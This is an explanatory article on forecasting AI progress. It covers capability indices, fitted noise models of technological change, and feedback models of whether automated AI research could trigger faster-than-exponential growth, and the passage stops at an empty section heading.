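# Fitted noise models and the odds that automated AI research will speed up AI progress

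## Two ways AI progress could outrun its trend

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that improve AI systems. If it goes far enough, AI progress could speed up, because each new system would help to build the next. Forecasters estimate the odds of this in two ways. Some fit a trend and random noise to the record of past AI progress, then calculate how often noise of that size would produce a sudden jump. Others model the research process itself and estimate how much faster it would run as AI took over more of the work. The second group objects that the noise in the record comes from research that people did, so it may carry little information about research that AI systems do.

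### Measuring how able AI systems are

Both methods need a capability series, a sequence of dated scores that tracks how capable the best AI systems are. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) makes a poor series. Nearly every system fails it at first, but a few months or years later the best systems score close to 100%, and it can no longer measure improvement. Two series avoid this problem in different ways.

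The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. It gives each AI model a single score that combines its results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

score = logistic(α(C − D)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

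A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, one 20 points above scores 88%, and one 40 points above scores 98%, so the last 20 points of capability raise the score by only 10 percentage points.

The index gets past that ceiling by linking benchmarks through the models they share. If models A and B both have scores on an easy benchmark, and B and C both have scores on a hard one, then B's results put A and C on the same scale, even though A and C have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. By June 2026 Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four of them to get an index score.

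The zero point and unit of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. A single score therefore means nothing on its own, but two slopes can be compared, because a series that climbs twice as fast as before does so in any unit. Epoch also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so the scores of old models can shift slightly. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Anthropic cautions that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

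The other series, the time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its unit is human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length t. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

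probability of success = logistic(β(log h − log t)).

Here h is the time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI system can work by itself. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

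Charts of the time horizon usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height. The horizons range from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300, so on an ordinary axis most of the early models would sit along the bottom. A logarithmic axis also turns steady doubling into a straight line, whose slope gives the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues regressed log h on release date and found a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). They were more confident in that slope than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons up or down together. They also tried a linear trend and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date), but the exponential fitted far better than either.

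ECI already behaves like a logarithm, so there is no need to take its logarithm. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of the horizon and found an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

It is harder to know how far to trust small bends in either series, because neither scale is certain to be evenly spaced. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Modelling assumptions determine the spacing on both scales. For the time horizon, there is direct evidence of uneven spacing. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results on a later suite of 228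 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI system rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose close to linearly in log time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten. Successive models crossing that flat stretch could show a burst of growth on the chart after only modest improvement.

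By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements at the top of the scale, above 16 hours, were unreliable because it lacked long enough tasks. It published a successor analysis in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

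### Drift, volatility and price

A simple statistical model of a capability series has two parts:

next year's score = this year's score + μ + σε.

The drift μ is the average rate at which the series rises. The term σε is a random shock, where ε is a random draw with an average of zero and a typical size of one, and the volatility σ is the usual size of departures from the drift. Suppose a series has a drift of 10 points a year and a volatility of 3. Rises of 7 or 13 points in a year are then ordinary, but a rise of 20 would be very surprising. Shocks in real data have several causes. A laboratory may find a better training method, which raises the series permanently. Several releases may come close together. The benchmarks may also happen to suit one model, which is a measurement error that tends to average out.

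The model is stationary if the drift and the distribution of the shocks do not change over time. The score itself keeps climbing, but the process behind its yearly changes stays the same. Stationarity lets a forecaster estimate μ and σ from old data and apply them to future years. The result is the probability that the model assigns to a defined outcome by a defined date.

The question is how likely AI is to make two years of progress at the old rate within one year, or, in a stricter version, three. With a doubling time of 207 days, the time horizon is multiplied by about 3.4 in a normal year. Two years of progress in one would multiply it by about 11.5, and three years in one by about 39. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, where the frontier rose about 0.55 units a year, two years of progress in one would be a rise of 1.1 units, roughly twice the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

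Both versions have a precedent. The looser one is close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company summarised in its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview as compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one. The stricter one comes from a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked for the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up computing power to get the same improvement with the older algorithms. If a newer model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The median answer was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8%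 among ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. With so few respondents, these medians are a rough guide to opinion, and they are based on judgement rather than a fitted model.

The survey's main question counted fast progress from any source, whereas Anthropic counts only acceleration that it can attribute to AI, because headcount, tools and computing power also affect a laboratory's pace. A noise model fitted to scores alone can estimate only the odds of fast progress from any source. Anthropic also doesn't equate doubled productivity per researcher with doubled progress, because it expects diminishing returns to research effort.

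The probability also depends on which period sets the old rate. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Measured against the slope before that date, the later trend already amounted to 1.9 years of progress per year. A probability for "two years in one" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster names the baseline period.

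### One jump, or a new rate

A series can meet the two-in-one definition through a tail event, which is an unusually large draw from an unchanged distribution of shocks, or through a growth-rate change, which is a lasting change in the drift. For example, an invented series with no ordinary noise might start at 0 and normally rise 10 points a year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
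| Old trend | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| One extra jump of 10 points in year 1 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Drift doubles to 20 points a year | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

After one year, the second and third rows show the same two years of progress, and no analysis of the scores alone could tell them apart. After that, the series with the jump goes back to 10 points a year and stays one year ahead of the old trend, while the series with the doubled drift is three years ahead by the end of year 3 and still gaining.

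The gap is larger than it looks because points on a scale like ECI represent doublings. At five points per doubling, a system starting with a time horizon of one minute would reach about an hour on the old trend. It would reach a little over four hours with the single jump, and about 68 hours, well over a working week, with the doubled drift. A drift that doubles once and then holds steady is a mild case, since in some models of automated research it keeps rising.

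### Why the rate might change

The suspected cause is a feedback loop. AI systems write code, run experiments and propose new methods at the companies that build AI. This work improves algorithms and training, which leads to a more capable system that can do more of the research, or do it better. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the core of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design machines better than itself, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

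Good's argument starts from a machine that surpasses people at everything, which current systems do not. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. But the feedback loop could start well before full automation, with systems that only speed up part of the work, and Anthropic says it set its threshold to catch these early stages.

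A stationary noise model treats the jump in the table's second row as a large value of ε, and the fitted volatility determines how rare such values are. The model gives no direct estimate for the third row, because stationarity means that μ never changes. Past volatility might still help estimate the odds that automated research will change the drift if the record already contains changes of rate like the one in 2024, which a model with a single fixed drift would count as extra noise. Or the loop might be different enough from anything in the record that the odds have to be estimated from other evidence.

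## How a fitted noise model prices a jump

A fitted noise model assigns a probability to a jump. A method for calculating this probability comes from research on technology costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, fitted a trend and random noise to the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and checked how far off the resulting forecasts would have been. The same mathematics applies to AI capability scores, even though they rise as the technology improves, while costs fall.

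### Shocks that stay and shocks that fade

Moore's law is Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond started from a general form of it, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year, so the logarithm of the cost follows a straight line. Actual costs deviate from this line, and a forecaster can model the deviations in two ways.

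The traditional way is to scatter the data around a fixed line:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t).

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, and e(t) is a random error that is independent from year to year. For ECI, y would be the score itself. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, the same kind of model as the one set out earlier for capability series:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

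The shock n(t) is normally distributed with standard deviation K, the volatility. Each year starts where the last one ended, so after t years the series equals y(0) + μt plus the sum of all the shocks so far.

Suppose a series starts at 100, has a drift of 10 points a year, and gains 15 points in the first year. If the model treats noise as variation around a fixed line, the best forecast for the end of the second year is still 120. If it treats the series as a random walk, the best forecast is 125, because the extra 5 points are permanent.

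The choice matters more at longer horizons. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a university teaching note, derives the forecast error for each model, assuming the parameters are known. The error variance is the same at every horizon for a fixed line but grows in proportion to the horizon for a random walk, so the random walk's range of likely outcomes is three times as wide nine years ahead as one year ahead. According to the note, most economists distrust the fixed-line ranges because real outcomes fall outside them too often, especially at long horizons.

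Epoch AI publishes a fixed-line forecast for ECI. It fits a straight line to the record-setting scores since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Those scores rose by 14 points a year. The forecast includes a band that should have a 90% chance of containing the next record-setting model. The band widens from about 6 points in August 2025 to about 10 points in January 2027 because the slope of the line is uncertain. Shocks do not accumulate in this forecast, so a lucky year has no effect on where later models should fall.

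The noise in a capability series probably includes both lasting advances and measurement errors. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series were too short for a formal test between the two models. Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk because it forecast better on average, particularly over short horizons.

### How large the errors should be

A forecaster who has the last m yearly changes estimates the drift as their average:

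μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m.

Everything between the two end points cancels out. The forecast for τ years ahead is then y(t) + μ̂τ. Subtracting it from the actual outcome gives the forecast error:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ).

The future shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes that each have variance K², which gives it a variance of K²/m. But a mistake in the drift repeats every year. Over τ years it grows τ-fold, and its variance grows by τ², to τ²K²/m. The past shocks that distorted the estimate are independent of the shocks still to come, so the two variances add:

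variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

With five past changes, the variance is 1.2K² one year ahead, and most of it comes from the coming year's shock. Five years ahead it is 10K², half from future shocks and half from error in the estimated drift. Twenty years ahead it is 100K², and error in the estimated drift accounts for four fifths of it.

The forecaster doesn't know K either, and has to estimate it from how widely the same m changes spread around their average:

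K̂² = sum of (change − μ̂)² / (m − 1).

The estimate K̂ is unreliable when m is small. If the past few years were unusually calm, K̂ is too low, and an ordinary later error looks very large relative to it. Dividing the error by the true K and by √(τ + τ²/m) would give a standard normal variable. Dividing by K̂ instead of K gives a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which is a bell curve with heavier tails. The degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information about the spread, and there are m − 1 rather than m because the average is estimated from the same data.

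For a given m, the t distribution is the same for every technology and horizon. This let Farmer and Lafond pool thousands of errors from series that were much too short to test individually.

### Good years that follow good years

Independent shocks turned out to be too simple. In most of the series, a year of unusually fast improvement tended to precede another one. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

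y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1).

If θ is 0.5, half of this year's shock v carries over to next year. One possible cause is that many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year produces such carry-over by itself.

If s² is the variance of v, the variance of a yearly change is K² = (1 + θ²)s². The same simple forecast now has an error variance of s²A*, where

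A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m).

Setting θ to zero gives the earlier formula. When the parameters are known, carry-over doesn't change the error variance one year ahead. Over long horizons it multiplies the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 for θ = 0.63, because good years cluster together and so do bad ones.

No single series was long enough to give a reliable θ, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all technologies. Averaging the estimates from individual series gave 0.25, but 0.63 best reproduced the actual size of the forecast errors.

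### The test on 53 technologies

The data came mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database and covered chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 series and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. The remaining 53 series ranged in length from 8 years (the sweetener sorbitol) to 79 years (American milk).

They made hindcasts, forecasts from a past date that use only the data available at that date. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes and forecast each later year in the series up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the volatility estimated at the time and by the growth factor for its horizon. If the model was right, the scaled errors for milk one year ahead and memory chips fifteen years ahead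 should follow the same t distribution.

The squared errors grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, but without carry-over the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ = 0.63 gave a good match at almost every horizon. To test the shape of the distribution, Farmer and Lafond simulated the whole dataset 10,000 times and measured how often chance alone would produce a mismatch as large as the one they saw. With θ = 0.63, this happened 16% to 21% of the time, depending on the measure of mismatch, so they accepted that version. With θ = 0.25, it happened about 1% of the time or less, and independent shocks fit even worse.

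This is good evidence, with some qualifications. Farmer and Lafond picked 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors, so that match isn't an independent test, although one number did have to fit 20 horizons. They also used hindsight to select the technologies. Nuclear electricity was among the 13 they dropped because it became more expensive over its recorded history, but a forecaster in the early years could not have known to leave it out. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

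For these technologies, forecast errors kept shrinking as the window of past changes grew from 4 to 16, roughly as the formula predicts for a constant drift. This is evidence for stationarity, because if the drifts had wandered a lot, old data would have made the forecasts worse and a short window of recent changes would have worked best.

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels. From 33 yearly price changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 (a fall of about 10% a year) and a K of 0.15. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the formula puts the median forecast for 2030 at about $0.15. The probability that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 was about 5%. With the same drift and volatility but independent shocks, it would have been about 1.3%, so the carry-over nearly quadrupled the probability.

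The best-known way to add a cause of progress to the model is Wright's law, which ties cost to the total quantity produced so far instead of to the date. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared the two approaches and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Asking experts is the main alternative to fitting data, and its record is worse. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for decades. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that Meng and colleagues (2021) found projections of energy costs based on Wright's law to be more accurate than expert judgement.

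### The probability of two years' progress in one

A series with drift μ and volatility K makes two years of progress in one if it gains 2μ. The expected gain is μ, so the shock has to add another μ. When μ and K are known, the probability of such a jump depends only on their ratio, because it is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds μ/K.

Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose by 15.5 points a year after April 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. As an illustration, if the drift is 15.5 and K is 4, two years of progress in one year would be a gain of 31 points. That would require a shock of 15.5 points, or 15.5/4 = 3.88 standard deviations. The probability of a shock at least that large is 0.005%, about 1 in 19,000.

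Now suppose the forecaster has only three past yearly changes, with the same average of 15.5 and an estimated K of 4. The standard deviation of the one-year error rises to 4 × √(1 + 1/3) = 4.62, and the required surprise falls to 3.36 of these larger units. The error now follows a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which the probability of exceeding x has a simple form:

½(1 − x/√(x² + 2)).

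For x = 3.36 this is 3.9%. The table separates the effects and adds some longer records.

| What the forecaster has | Required surprise, in standard units | Distribution | Probability of 31 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact drift and exact K | 3.88 | Normal | 0.005% |
| Exact K, drift from 3 changes | 3.36 | Normal | 0.04% |
| Drift and K from 3 changes | 3.36 | t, 2 degrees of freedom | 3.9% |
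| Drift and K from 5 changes | 3.54 | t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.2% |
| Drift and K from 10 changes | 3.69 | t, 9 degrees of freedom | 0.25% |
| Drift and K from 30 changes | 3.81 | t, 29 degrees of freedom | 0.03% |

The probability of the jump rises more than 700-fold between the first row and the third, mostly because K is uncertain. Three changes are too few to estimate volatility reliably. The estimate has a 22% chance of being less than half the true value, and if the true K were 8 instead of 4, a gain of 31 points would no longer be remarkable. The 4% figure is also beyond the range that Farmer and Lafond tested. They could not use windows shorter than four changes because their test relied on average squared errors, and three changes give a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance.

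The assumed K of 4 is probably too low for a random walk. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also noisier, and K was typically about three quarters of the drift plus a small constant. Transistors were among the steadiest, with a drift about 2.1 times their volatility, which would imply a 1.9% probability of two years' progress in one year. For solar panels, the ratio was 0.67, which would imply a probability of 25%. A ratio of 3.88 would make AI much steadier than either.

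In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the best ECI score rose by 3.8 points in the year to the end of August 2024, by 20.0 in the next year and by 12.5 in the year after that. The average gain is 12.1 points and the estimated volatility, K, is 8.1. The t distribution then gives a probability of about 9% to a gain of 31 points or more in one year. But much of that volatility comes from the contrast between the slow first year and the two that followed, so the acceleration of 2024 itself raises the estimated probability of another large shock.

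Shocks with fatter tails than the normal distribution also raise the probability of a jump. In the example with exact parameters, replacing the normal shocks with t-distributed ones (three degrees of freedom, same standard deviation of 4) raises it from 0.005% to 0.34%. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of fat tails in their forecast errors, and in their simulations fat tails mattered mostly at short horizons. Even with fat tails, the jump is still a single large draw, and the expected gain in the following year is still 15.5 points.

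### An unknown drift and a moving one

The τ²/m term doesn't cover the risk that AI progress speeds up for good, as a longer horizon shows. Suppose the ECI gains 31 points a year for three years, 93 points in all, when the forecast was 46.5. Under the model with exact parameters and a K of 4, the probability of a total that high is about 1 in 100 billion. With parameters estimated from three past changes, it is 2.1%, not far below the 3.9% for a single year.

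The model's drift never changes, so that 2.1% is not the probability of an acceleration. A three-year surprise can happen because three changes gave a poor estimate of the drift, because K was larger than it seemed, or by luck. If the true drift was 25 all along, progress never sped up, and the forecaster had underestimated the drift.

At a three-year horizon, τ²/m is 3 with three past changes, 0.3 with thirty, and 0.03 with three hundred. The term nearly vanishes as the record grows, even though more data doesn't make a future change in the drift any less likely.

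Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, lists four sources of forecast uncertainty: random errors, estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the data will continue. Farmer and Lafond's formula covers the first two, which is more than most forecasting software does. The blog's author had earlier tested a common family of models on data not used to fit them, and found that ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained only 71% to 87%.

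Making room for a moving drift takes another parameter. Let the drift itself change at the start of each forecast year by a random amount with standard deviation d. The first year's change affects all τ yearly gains, the second year's affects τ − 1 of them, and so on, which adds

d²(τ² + (τ−1)² + … + 1)

to the error variance. This sum doesn't contain m, so no amount of past data shrinks it. It also grows faster than τ². With an invented d of 3 points and exact starting values, the probability of 31 points in one year rises only from 0.005% to 0.1%. But the probability of 93 points in three years rises from 1 in 100 billion to about 1 in 5,000.

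Farmer and Lafond knew that a varying drift could make errors grow this fast, but they saw no sign of it in their hindcasts, even though some of their series contain clear breaks in trend. This is a reason to keep d small for technologies like theirs. For AI, d depends on how much automated research could change the drift, and the other 53 technologies had no comparable way of improving themselves.

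## How AI research can speed up its own progress

A forecaster can let the drift vary at random without explaining why it would change or in which direction. In models of automated research, the drift changes because of a feedback loop, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems enlarging the research workforce that builds their successors. Writing the loop as an equation lets a forecaster work out when progress would accelerate and how quickly.

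### The feedback exponent

The simplest version of the equation is

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is AI capability or efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of increase, the constant k sets the overall pace, and r is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r−1).

If r is 1, the growth rate is always k. A then doubles at regular intervals and its logarithm follows a straight line, like the trend in a stationary noise model. If r is below 1, proportional growth slows as A rises. With r = ½, for example, A eventually grows as the square of time, and with r = 0 it gains the same amount every year. If r is above 1, every gain raises the growth rate, so A grows faster than exponentially.

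Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. For r = 1.2 this factor is 0.87, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. These times shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, even though there are infinitely many of them:

12 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)) ≈ 93 months.

At that date the curve reaches infinity, which makes it a finite-time singularity.

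| Feedback exponent r | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 242 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 70 months |

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity this way. Researchers usually assume that the equation will stop fitting before then, but it could still describe a long stretch of progress.

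The early part of the curve matters more for the odds of two years' progress in one. For any r above 1, the growth rate at time t is the starting rate divided by (1 − t/t*), where t* is the date of the singularity. The pace has therefore doubled halfway to the singularity and tripled two thirds of the way there. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the pace doubles after about 46 months and triples after about 62. With the same first doubling, r = 1.02 also produces a singularity, but it is 73 years away, and the pace takes 36 years to double. How far r is above 1 therefore matters more for a forecast of the next few years than whether it is above 1.

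### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 for how research produces new ideas, and many models of AI research start from it:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for duplication. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output, because some repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

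Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies their output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. If the number of researchers stays the same, the proportional growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles. Progress can still be steadily exponential if the workforce keeps growing, in which case technology grows 1.4 times as fast as the workforce. Jones attributed steady technological growth to a growing population that supplies more researchers.

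AI could enlarge the research workforce without any more people. Suppose AI systems can already do research as well as a person, and let A be their computational efficiency. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many copies. If C is the computing power available for research, then AI labour is

L = CA.

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, this is the feedback equation with r = 1 + λ − β. In the illustration, r is 1.2. More efficient AI speeds up progress by adding researchers, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which slows it down. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

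The assumption that L = CA treats labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses the combined input L^α C^(1−α), where α is the weight on labour. The feedback exponent then becomes 1 + αλ − β. With α = 0.6 and the same λ and β as before, the exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.92, so progress at fixed computing power slows down instead of accelerating.

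Even this version may overstate the feedback, because in it enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether the two inputs are instead complements, so that extra labour achieves little without extra computing power.

The equation also leaves out improvements in the quality of AI researchers. Ord calls the process it describes a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) illustrates why quality matters. If only the quantity of labour counted, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper. The paper therefore adds a second feedback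 channel, in which more capable systems can do research tasks that earlier ones could not do at all.

### Another quantity called r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also use the letter r, but for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research input so far doubles. The second paper reports estimates both above and below 1.

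The two quantities have the same threshold, because λ/β and 1 + λ − β are both above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Away from the threshold they differ:

feedback exponent − 1 = β × (λ/β − 1).

The ratio of λ to β is enough to show whether progress would accelerate, but not how quickly. The ratio is 1.4 both when λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.35 and β = 0.25, but the feedback exponent is 1.2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. If the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases, the singularity is 93 months away in the first and 179 months away in the second.

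### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

The form kA^r is a convenient choice, and with it all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord asked whether this is true of growth in general. If dA/dt = f(A) for some function f that is always positive, then a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time to reach infinity:

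t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It holds for A raised to any power above 1, such as A^1.2, but not for A log A, which still produces growth faster than exponential.

When f(A) is proportional to A log A, the logarithm of A doubles at regular intervals. If A rises from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 after two years and 100 million after three. A grows by a larger factor each year, but it remains finite at every date.

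Growth could be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because larger groups share more ideas. Ord found this plausible but thought only a narrow range of functions would produce such growth. Duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth back below exponential, and a slightly stronger dependence on log A would create a singularity.

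### How long each round takes

All these equations assume that every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the "generation time", and argues that a singularity depends mainly on how quickly that time shrinks.

If every round takes six months, there can't be a singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, f(A) = A² leads to a singularity in the continuous equation, but adding A² in each fixed-length round leads to growth like that from f(A) = A log A, which is extremely fast but always finite. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found the same for a continuous version of the loop in which improvements affect research only after a fixed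 delay.

Ord's theorem covers the case where the generation time can change. A singularity then occurs if and only if the generation times of all the rounds have a finite sum and A grows without bound as the rounds go on.

Suppose the nth round takes 12/n months, so the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Their total time has no limit as rounds are added, so there is no singularity, however much each round adds. If the nth round takes 12/n² months instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months. A singularity then follows even if every round adds the same small amount, or if the gains shrink from round to round but their total still has no limit.

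A falling doubling time is therefore not enough for a singularity, even if progress accelerates enormously. If rounds always take six months, but the gain per round grows from one doubling to two and then four, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then one and a half.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early version of the loop. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, including machines as capable as people, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If society spends at a rate R on adding machines, then

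dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac.

Solomonoff chose the constant a so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years. The two equations combine into

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and the community grows like A in the feedback equation with r = 2. When R is 0.1, buying machines equal to the whole human community would take ten years if prices stayed the same. In the model, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens this to about four and a half years. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations no longer hold, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

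Ord retells the example with simpler numbers. AI researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The rounds add up to four years, and speed doubles in each one, so both conditions of the theorem hold.

### When rounds stop getting shorter

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could keep falling towards zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can redesign the software around it within seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out soon if the model itself stayed the same.

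Davidson and Houlden suggested that developers could keep training from becoming a bottleneck by using some of the efficiency gains to train the next system faster instead of making it better. They roughly estimated that when progress is accelerating, its pace doubles with every five doublings of software efficiency. Using one extra doubling to halve the training time raises that number to six. This slows the acceleration only a little, but the method works only while training can still get shorter.

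Suppose that no doubling in Ord's retelling of Solomonoff can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. From then on, growth is exponential again, at eight times the original pace.

Ord finds this general pattern plausible for automated research. At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially at the old rate. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, A grows exponentially at a new, much higher rate, until it eventually approaches a ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, this would appear as a straight line that bends upwards into a steeper one and later levels off.

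In that pattern, a forecaster who measured r only on the steeper line would get 1, even though AI was doing all the research. Progress can be rapid without a singularity, or even growth that keeps accelerating. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, and Ord notes that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### The limits of measured returns

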